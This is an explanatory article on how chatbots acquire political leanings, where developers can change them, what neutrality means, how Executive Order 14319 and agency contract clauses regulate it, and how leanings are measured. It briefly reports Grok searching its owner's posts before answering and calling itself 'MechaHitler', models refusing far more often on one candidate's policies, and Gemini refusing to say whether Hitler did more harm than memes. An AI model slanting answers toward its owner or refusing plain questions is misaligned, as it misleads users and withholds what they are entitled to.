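# Setting a chatbot's political leanings: methods, unintended results and how precise the control is

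## What a chatbot's political lean is and where developers can change it

A chatbot's political lean is the consistent tendency of its answers to favor one side on contested political questions, as measured by a stated test. Developers can change it, sometimes within a day. In July 2025, a user of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, the head of Grok's developer xAI, posted in response, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning" (Latin Times, 2025). According to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Grok answered the same question after the fix with "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own worries.

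xAI launched Grok in November 2023. Much of its work happens in public: as Czopek (2025) explained for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, an X user can tag the account @grok under any post, ask whether the post is accurate, and get a short reply that everyone else can read. Musk's holding company owned both xAI and X until it merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, a deal that Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes. Musk offers Grok as the alternative to "woke" chatbots, meaning ones with progressive politics built in, but has also agreed with right-wing users who find Grok itself too liberal, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. The complaint about rivals has not softened. In Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) the alternative to a victory for Grok is rule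 by "an insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI".

It takes more than one altered answer to show a lean, because language models pick their words partly by chance and a small change in the question can change the reply. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a model's ideology the way political scientists treat a senator's, as a pattern in a long record of votes, without claiming that any belief lies behind it. They tested 43 models on congressional bills, Supreme Court cases and survey questions. Many models' overall scores looked moderate but were averages of strongly partisan answers on separate topics. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another, which a single left-right score can hide. Despite this limitation, such scores place most models'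 default answers on the left and liberal side, as Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) found again in *POW*, an audit of models from eight developers.

### How training produces a lean

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents through the model and adjusts its weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next fragment of a word. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In a side-by-side example in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model continues an instruction as if it were a passage of text, while the finished version of the same model responds to it.

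Two further stages turn the base model into a chatbot. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case requests paired with good answers. Preference training then pushes the model toward answers that human or AI raters score higher. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict the raters' scores and use it as an automatic grader. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Researchers call a model that has been through these stages instruction-tuned.

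A base model's pretraining text contains both left-wing and right-wing views, and before any of that, the model continues in whichever voice the opening words suggest. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the openings of sentences to complete. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege".

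*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the training data of three open model families. The researchers sampled the documents and used two other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In the pretraining collections, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. OLMo 3 was the only family for which they could examine every stage of training, and the imbalance was much larger in its later data. The ratio was 6.3 to one in the fine-tuning examples and 4.5 to one in the preference data, although less than 3% of either set was political.

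Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions of the models trained on them. The correlation averaged 0.88. For OLMo it already exceeded 0.9 at the base stage, and the later stages changed the strength of the model's positions but not their direction. However, the correlation is based on only eight issues, and it doesn't show whether rebalancing the documents would rebalance the model. In a check against human labels, the sorting also missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

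Earlier work attributed more of the lean to training after pretraining. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 instruction-tuned models vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each, and 16 of them picked Biden every time. Base versions of three of the models were less uniform. Mixtral's gave Trump 53 votes, Llama 3's gave him 15 and Qwen 1.5's gave him none, though the Llama votes are suspect because all 15 came when Trump's name was listed first. When the models wrote freely about the candidates' policies in response to neutrally worded questions, the gap in positive tone between Biden and Trump was also larger for the instruction-tuned versions (0.184) than for their base models (0.127). The models are now several generations old, and Potter and colleagues could not tell which part of the later training was responsible for the difference.

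The reward model may be one source of a chatbot's political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing the political material they could find. These models still favored left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, though on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher. The researchers mostly ruled out quirks of style as the explanation, so the cause remains unknown.

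However, a tilted grader does not necessarily tilt the chatbot very far. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout the later training and asked the copies 550 value-laden questions. Most of the change in the answers came from fine-tuning, and it happened early. Two of the fine-tuning datasets changed answers on immigration, though nobody had assembled either one to teach a view on it. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the run. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, added almost no neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

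Ordinary preference training then changed the model's stances fairly little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets take similar positions, though one method still raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that did differ in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances. A developer who wants to use this stage for political ends therefore has to deliberately supply pairs whose answers take different positions.

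More recent comparisons found that later training also made models' answers more balanced or neutral, so its effect is not simply to push them left. Tam's instruction-tuned Llama gave balanced, several-sided text on all the political prompts, including those on which its base version had taken a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Google's Gemma to 22.1% in the instruction-tuned version, from zero to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Tam suggests that the left lean in other research may come from forced-choice tests, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers and cannot say that there are arguments on both sides. That is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Potter and colleagues also measured a gap in tone in free text.

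Chatbots' geopolitical leanings seem to come almost entirely from the training stages after pretraining. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of base and finished models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference about China, whereas the finished version favoured China at odds of about 18 to one. In six of the seven families, the shift after pretraining went in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. The test did not measure left-right leanings, and Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have leanings that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out.

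The evidence is mixed, but pretraining probably gives a chatbot the range of political viewpoints it can express, along with a mild lean, and fine-tuning probably determines which viewpoint it expresses by default.

### Four places to intervene

Developers can influence a chatbot's answers at several points besides training. In 2025, the news agency AFP asked Grok whom it supported in an election for mayor of New York. Before the model receives a question like this, xAI's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains the developer's written instructions on how to answer. The model may then search. In AFP's test, according to the report carried by SpaceDaily, Grok looked up polls and then Musk's posts on X. The model's weights then produce an answer word by word from the instructions, the question and the search results. Finally, a filter can check the finished answer and block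 it.

Changing the weights is the slowest and most expensive of these. The developer has to collect examples, run the training and test the model again, which takes at least days and often months. It is also the hardest change for outsiders to see, since most companies publish neither the weights nor the training data. But it affects every product built on the model, whatever instructions the model receives.

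A developer can rewrite a system prompt, which is just text, in minutes and at almost no cost. xAI added one line to Grok's over a weekend in July 2025 and removed it that Tuesday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Outsiders can read a system prompt only if the company publishes it or somebody extracts it; xAI promised in May 2025 to post Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub. A system prompt affects only the versions of a chatbot that use it. Businesses could use a version of Grok without the public bot's instructions, and its answers to the same political questions were much more neutral, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's tests, *New York Times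 says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*.

In retrieval, the model searches for web pages or social media posts while answering and uses what it finds. The developer can add or exclude sources quickly and at little cost. But the developer does not write the sources, so the answers can shift when online content changes, even if the company changes nothing. Users can see part of this process if the chatbot displays its searches, which is how AFP noticed the visits to Musk's posts that only certain questions triggered.

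An output filter is quick to install and cheap to run, but it can only block an answer or replace it with a refusal. It cannot change how the model reasons. xAI used one in July 2025, when it announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Users cannot examine a blocked answer, so a filter that blocked one side's answers more often would be hard to detect without many paired questions. The models that Potter and colleagues tested declined 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 16.9% of those about Trump's. Those refusals may not have come from a separate filter, but a biased filter would look the same from outside.

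### What would count as precise control

A developer has precise control over a model's politics only if the intended answers change by the intended amount, other answers stay the same, and the result holds across wordings and over time. Changing one answer is easy, but it doesn't establish that control. The same three tests apply to all the cases that follow, whether left-coded or right-coded.

Grok's reply about fertility rates passes at most the easiest part of the test, because the answer Musk disliked was gone. One reply cannot show whether the fix also changed answers on taxes or abortion. Such a change, on subjects the developer did not mean to touch, is called spillover. One reply also cannot show whether a user who asked what the West should fear most would have got the same answer, that week or a month later.

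Rewording a question can remove a model's apparent preference for one answer. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models thousands of questions with many acceptable answers, 30 times each, and then set the same questions in everyday situations. When asked for a random number, one model said 42 in 73% of tries, but it did so in only 13% when the request was set in a situation such as choosing a raffle ticket. Across the four models, about a quarter of such fixed preferences survived the rewording. In OLMo 3, most of the preferences that survived were already present after pretraining, while nearly all of those added by later training stages did not survive.

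None of those questions was political, and we have some reason to expect political positions to be more stable. Ceron and colleagues tested the models on 72 versions of each policy statement, including negations and reversals, and OLMo's positions kept the same direction from the base model onward. But OLMo's later training data leaned the same way as its pretraining text, and a developer who wants to move a model against its pretraining doesn't have that help.

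## Choosing the target: what neutrality means and what the US government requires

Before developers can adjust a chatbot's politics, they have to decide where it should stand. Many aim for neutrality, and since July 2025 US policy has required federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. But people use "neutral" to mean at least four things, and on many questions a chatbot can't do all of them: giving both sides, declining to take a side, matching the views of the average citizen, and following the evidence.

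### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose a user asks a factual but messy question: which side has committed more political violence in the United States? A chatbot that gives both sides would describe left-wing and right-wing attacks at similar length, which suggests similar totals even if the totals differ. A chatbot that declines to take sides would withhold a fact that the user asked for. Matching the average citizen is worse still, because partisans tend to blame the other party, and the average of their opposite beliefs may be "about equal" regardless of what happened.

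If neutrality means following the evidence, a chatbot asked whether the left or the right commits more political violence has no single number to report. In most published counts of killings by domestic extremists since the 1990s, the right is responsible for more than the left, while a count of bombings in the early 1970s would probably show the opposite. The result also depends on whether researchers count deaths, attacks or foiled plots, and on how they classify attackers with muddled motives. A careful answer can explain this and give the totals on each measure, but it will displease one party, and a test based on equal treatment of left and right may record it as a political lean.

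With abortion, the ranking of the four targets is almost reversed. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, giving both sides works well, because the chatbot can set out the argument from the moral status of the fetus and the argument from a woman's authority over her own body, and leave the user to judge. The user also loses little if the chatbot declines to give an opinion. Matching the average citizen means taking a position. Most national polls find that a majority of Americans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, so this chatbot would be moderately pro-choice in the United States and might take a different position abroad. Evidence can inform the debate, for example on the medical effects of a ban, but it cannot settle how much a fetus matters morally, so a chatbot that claims to get its answer from the evidence alone is also relying on a moral premise.

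In practice, developers mix these targets. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces the instructions that Anthropic published for its Claude Opus 4.7 model. When asked to argue for a position, the model should make the best case its defenders would make, then end with opposing views or factual disputes, even if it agrees with the position. It should refuse such requests as harmful only in extreme cases, such as calls for targeted political violence. It should also be cautious about sharing its own opinions on live political debates.

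Encyclopedias have been trying to define neutrality for longer than chatbot developers have. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares xAI's online encyclopedia with the older one, uses an eight-part definition modeled on Wikipedia's policy. It says a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and avoids exaggerating fringe views. "Proportionally" allows an article on political violence to give groups unequal space if their records differ, but an editor still has to decide the proportions. The researchers used language models to judge the articles, and when they removed the definition from the instructions and reassessed 100 pairs of articles, the verdicts hardly changed. The models therefore seem to apply a similar standard without being given one, though they may well have learned it from Wikipedia.

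Another option, proposed in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), is to define neutrality by the approval of human raters. This differs from matching average opinion, because people on both sides of the abortion debate could approve of an answer that neither side would have written. This definition works less well for the question about violence, where a true answer may please only one side.

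The most practical solution is probably to let the target depend on the question. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts, who settled on a flowchart that first sorts a prompt by type and then applies the standards for that type. Each standard consists of named rules with examples of answers that pass and fail. A developer could use the same approach to judge answers to the question about violence by their evidence and answers to the question about abortion by their balance. This removes much of the conflict between the targets, but people would then dispute how to sort the questions. The parties disagree, for example, about whether "Is the tax system fair?" has a factual answer.

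### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that true political neutrality in AI is neither feasible nor always desirable. They summarize their reasoning in Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025). Even a moderate opinion is a political position, and an answer that seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another. Judging a system by its developers' intent or its effect on users doesn't avoid the problem, since both are hard to measure. Bias can also enter when people choose the training data and decide how the system should respond.

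According to BlueSky Thinking's *The ChatGPT selfies that capture the myth of neutral technology* (2026), an experiment led Buyl, De Bie and colleagues at Ghent University to a similar conclusion, that a model's stance reflects the worldview of its creators. They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and scored how positively each model portrayed each person. The descriptions differed systematically between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West, and also among American models.

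Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight techniques for approximating it, some for single answers and others for whole systems or for the range of systems available. The flowchart in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* likewise ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality".

A stronger reply is that people can often recognize a departure from neutrality without knowing where the neutral point is. They can see the bias, for example, if a model writes a flattering poem about one party's candidate and refuses to write one about the other's. The impossibility argument rules out a guarantee of perfect neutrality, but it doesn't show that all models are equally biased or that a developer cannot make one less so. Equal treatment is still an incomplete standard, because testing for it can show whether a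 chatbot applies its rules consistently, but not which rule it should apply to a question like the one about political violence.

### What Executive Order 14319 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It does not restrict what companies sell to other customers, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

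The order's opening section describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its broad definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on those grounds, and "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order gives three examples without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images, as Google's Gemini had done. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

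All three of the order's examples are left-coded. The order does not mention that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" about two weeks before Trump signed it, an incident Stanford HAI cites alongside Gemini's images of female popes.

The order then sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", matches the target of following the evidence. It requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is closer to declining to take sides. It requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The two principles could conflict on the question about political violence, since a truthful answer may look partisan to the side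 it reflects worse on. The order has no rule for which principle prevails.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, 120 days to write guidance. The guidance had to account for technical limitations, leave vendors free to take different approaches and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. New contracts must then include the two principles. A vendor that fails to comply gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then terminates the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an advocacy group that thinks an agency has bought a biased model cannot sue under it.

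### Unintended leans and published slants

The key sentence of the neutrality principle requires that developers not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or they are "readily accessible" to the user. The first exception is straightforward. For example, a federal employee who asks for the conservative case against a carbon tax can have it.

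On a plain reading, a lean that nobody intended does not violate this sentence. The sentence may therefore not cover a large part of the problem it addresses, because much of the lean that researchers have traced seems to be unintended. It came from the mix of pretraining documents and from datasets that nobody had assembled to teach a view.

An agency could respond that the preceding sentence, which requires neutral and nonpartisan tools, does not mention intent. But the same sentence forbids models that "manipulate" responses, and manipulation normally implies a purpose. It is also unclear how the requirement applies when a developer finds an accidental lean in its own tests and decides to leave it there.

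By contrast, the exception seems to permit a slant in a published system prompt. If a developer instructs its chatbot to argue for lower taxes whenever the economy comes up, and posts the instruction online, the judgment is partisan and intentional, but users can read it. The order's section on implementation supports this reading because it lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. An agency could still reject the product because it is not a nonpartisan tool. It could also argue that a file on a code-sharing site is not "readily accessible" to an employee who only sees a chat window.

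If the exception applies, a heavy slant in a public prompt would comply with the order, but a mild one that the developer deliberately added through undisclosed fine-tuning would not. This makes some sense as a disclosure rule, but it is an odd way to get neutral answers.

### From the order to contracts

OMB's guidance came on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Vought, the director of OMB, mostly turned the principles into duties to provide documents. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

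- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of the product that often covers its training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a channel through which users can report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, such as for a public chatbot, can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training that affects accuracy, and a reseller's changes. It can request the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired prompts on political topics. It should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It also exempts AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to free open-source models, but they should check such models against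 the principles before using them.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires two years after its date unless OMB extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model. The guidance also sets no passing score. An agency can collect a vendor's scores on paired prompts, but Vought did not specify how large a difference between left and right is too large.

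Individual agencies then wrote their own contract clauses, which differ on the points the order left open. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, includes a clause under which, by default, an AI system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This standard applies to the system's answers, so an unintended lean would breach it. A slant in a published prompt would probably breach it too, because the main exception is for users who explicitly request a particular perspective.

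The Energy Department's clause also has stronger enforcement. Contractors must test for bias, confirm compliance every year and correct any material bias at no extra cost, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. But the wording is too broad if taken literally, because "any viewpoint" includes the view that the moon landings were faked, which the truth-seeking half of the same clause requires the model to disfavor. For now, the letter does not cover contracts to manage and operate the department's sites.

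The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more to the wider market because many other agencies buy through its contracts. Its draft clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with both principles. GSA restored DEI as the example of a dogma. It also left out the order's exception for judgments that a user prompts or can easily find, so publishing a slanted prompt would no longer have been a defense. The draft let the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content", without having to reveal the tests. Contractors would have been liable for reasonable decommissioning costs.

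GSA published a revision on June 17. It no longer named DEI, but Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* says the neutrality provisions were the one area where it was stricter than the first draft. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, without the qualifier about commercial efforts. The revision also listed the routes by which a contractor must not introduce ideological bias. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) gives these as training data, fine-tuning, retrieval, system prompts and other configuration methods, which are most of the places where a developer can change a chatbot's lean.

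GSA dropped most of this after receiving more than 75 comments. The version it issued on September 28 requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a report on the news site FedScoop. This version weakens the truth-seeking requirement and removes both the demand for a neutral, nonpartisan tool and the ban on encoding partisan judgments. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the value of the affected order.

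However, the government kept its right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". It can now also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. Contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists any such principles.

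This version took effect on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It is a class deviation, a change that an agency can apply before it completes formal rulemaking. GSA has said that rulemaking with public comment will follow. GSA was scheduled to add the clause to its main government-wide purchasing program on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

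The Pentagon took a different approach in the same month. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory in an October 20 memo. The memo gave purchasing staff templates for requesting documents and writing the principles into contracts, with language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. The department's January 2026 AI strategy had already made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for purchases without defining it, according to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*.

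A developer who wants to sell one model across the government therefore has to meet different requirements at different agencies. The Energy Department judges the model's default answers, GSA asks for reasonable efforts toward accuracy but may test for ideology, and the Pentagon's requirements can vary by contract.

### The case for the order and the objections

The administration argues that ideological bias makes a model's output less accurate, and that the government is obliged not to buy tools that sacrifice truth to an agenda. This is a reasonable position for a customer to take. Studies place most models' default answers on the left, and the order's example of images celebrating some races but not others is plainly unequal treatment. An opinion piece, Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026), called the order's aim "an impossible objective, but not an unreasonable one".

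RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) shares the order's aim but prefers open tests on which companies compete to government certification. It cites as a model one developer's published set of 1,350 paired political prompts. Vought's memo mainly requests documents and test results from vendors, so it is closer to this approach than the order's title suggests.

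Procurement lawyers have objected mostly to the vagueness. Baker Botts warned in *GSA’s New AI Clause* that the March draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. A company that tests its model for bias against demographic groups, as state laws increasingly require, might find that the government treats the testing as ideological. Courts and industry practice have given other vague contract terms, such as "reasonable", a fairly settled meaning over many years, but "ideological" has no comparable history. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the wording with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

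Vendors were more worried about liability for things they cannot control. Many contractors sell software built on another company's model and cannot retrain it. The data company Palantir called the idea that it should be responsible for such models "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption", and a contractors' coalition said its members could not "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, the software industry's trade association, made a similar argument in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). It added that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to translate into technical measures that would stop users from drawing out a slanted answer.

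BSA also raised the False Claims Act, under which a contractor can owe triple damages for knowingly misstating its compliance with an important contract term to get paid. The risk is real because Vought told agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment. GSA has addressed much of BSA's concern by moving to "reasonable efforts" and capping the decommissioning costs. The order already excuses judgments that a user prompts, which partly addresses BSA's point about users.

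The secret tests are harder to defend. BSA wanted widely accepted public benchmarks instead, and ACT (2026), which represents small technology firms, asked GSA to disclose how it would evaluate models against the principles. Keeping the test questions secret has a good reason, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them and change nothing else, but that doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret.

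Four civil liberties groups made the most basic objections. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) told GSA that ideological neutrality is "neither technically definable nor measurable". This is too strong, because paired prompts measure one part of neutrality, which is whether a model treats similar requests from left and right alike. The groups are more convincing when they argue that the March draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming one disfavored viewpoint. As worded, the draft gave DEI only as an example and forbade right-coded slants just as much, but a vendor deciding what to fix first would reasonably look at the examples. GSA evidently saw some merit in the objection, since it dropped the example in June.

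In August 2026, EPIC (2026) and its partners raised a deeper worry about who decides, warning that undefined principles and government-designed benchmarks would let officials press developers to change their models to suit a particular administration. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes the White House as already pushing companies toward conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality". The order governs only what the government buys, so some critics overstate the case when they compare it to China's ideological tests for chatbots, a comparison noted by Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. Still, Crowell & Moring note that the US government is the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, so its requirements can affect products that everyone uses.

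The government's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss. In early 2026, Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude. The four organizations connect this to a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, whereas Nextgov says the administration based its case on a claim that models like Claude have political biases. A government with several reasons to drop a vendor can easily cite a neutrality standard that has not been defined.

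The final GSA clause reduces this risk but does not remove it. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told Will that it leaves "less opportunity for political weaponization", though an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of EFF agreed that the government should test models for bias, but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

### Applying the order to Grok

The order should apply to Grok as it does to any other model that an agency buys. In August 2025, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and allied organizations asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use, arguing in part that its record conflicted with the order's principles. GSA still signed an agreement with xAI the following month that offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency. None of the federal documents described above names Grok as compliant or noncompliant.

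Grok would not necessarily fail the order's neutrality test. xAI has promised to publish the chatbot's system prompts, and the order's exception for judgments that users can readily find may cover any slant in a published prompt. The Energy Department's clause would be harder to satisfy, because it concerns default answers and contains no such exception.

An agency would also have to test the version its employees would use, since the business version of Grok answered political questions much more neutrally than the public bot. GSA's March draft sensibly provided for testing a system "as deployed and configured for government users". Grok's posts on X are therefore weak evidence about the version a federal employee would use, unless that version shares the instructions or training that caused the slant in the posts.

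## Measuring the lean before and after a change

A developer who rewrites a chatbot's instructions or retrains it needs to measure its lean the same way before and after the change. Researchers mostly use four kinds of test: questionnaires with fixed answers, ratings by members of the public, open questions whose answers a judge sorts into left and right, and paired prompts that ask for the same help for opposite sides. These tests measure different things, so the same chatbot can score as right-leaning on one and left-leaning on another.

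### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, an online test of 62 propositions. Test-takers must agree or disagree with each one, with no neutral option, and are then placed on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. The test costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can repeat it. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026) describes the results of a systems engineer who gave the test to a long list of chatbots, at least five times each. Most landed in the left-libertarian quarter. Only Grok differed much, and Grok 4.3 landed further right than two newer versions.

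A forced-choice test shows which answer a model picks when it has to pick one, but few users make it do that. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of the 2026 midterms in which researchers demanded a single name. Grok named Republicans in 92% of its answers and an OpenAI model named Democrats in 97%, but the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose. The researchers had used the API, which gives programmers direct access to a model, often without the consumer app's instructions and safeguards.

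Counting the answers causes further problems. The order of the options can matter, as it did in Potter and colleagues' mock election. Statements also differ in how easy they are to endorse. Agreeing that the rich should pay somewhat more tax reveals much less than agreeing that the state should own all industry, but a simple tally gives both the same weight. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, correct for this with item response theory, a method from exam design that accounts for each question's difficulty. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also conclude that a single left-right scale is not enough.

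### Ratings by the public

Researchers can ask readers which way a model's answers slant rather than scoring the answers themselves. Andrew Hall of Stanford and his colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

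One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition because an execution leaves no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw that answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree, which raters saw as neutral.

The method can detect a deliberate change. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers contained more words like "balance" and "complex", and people found them less biased and trusted them more. But this also suggests that the test could be fooled, because cautious wording might earn a better rating even if the substance is no fairer.

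Raters may also reward neutrality where it is a mistake. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* cites a case from February 2024, when Google's Gemini would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. That answer is neutral, but it is terrible. Hall accepts that some facts or principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. The study mostly avoided this problem by using questions that depend on values.

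The bigger practical obstacle is cost. Hall considers surveys of this size too expensive to run regularly, so no developer could commission one for every edit to a system prompt. The results also go out of date quickly. Musk promised in mid-2025 to fix Grok's "idiotic" answer about Western civilization. When the team repeated the survey weeks later, in late summer, Grok had replaced OpenAI's models as the most left-slanted.

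### Open questions and the Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and classified each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The newspaper used the models' APIs without personalization and limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* It probably asked about 30 questions, since one right-only answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 counted as 3% in the published results.

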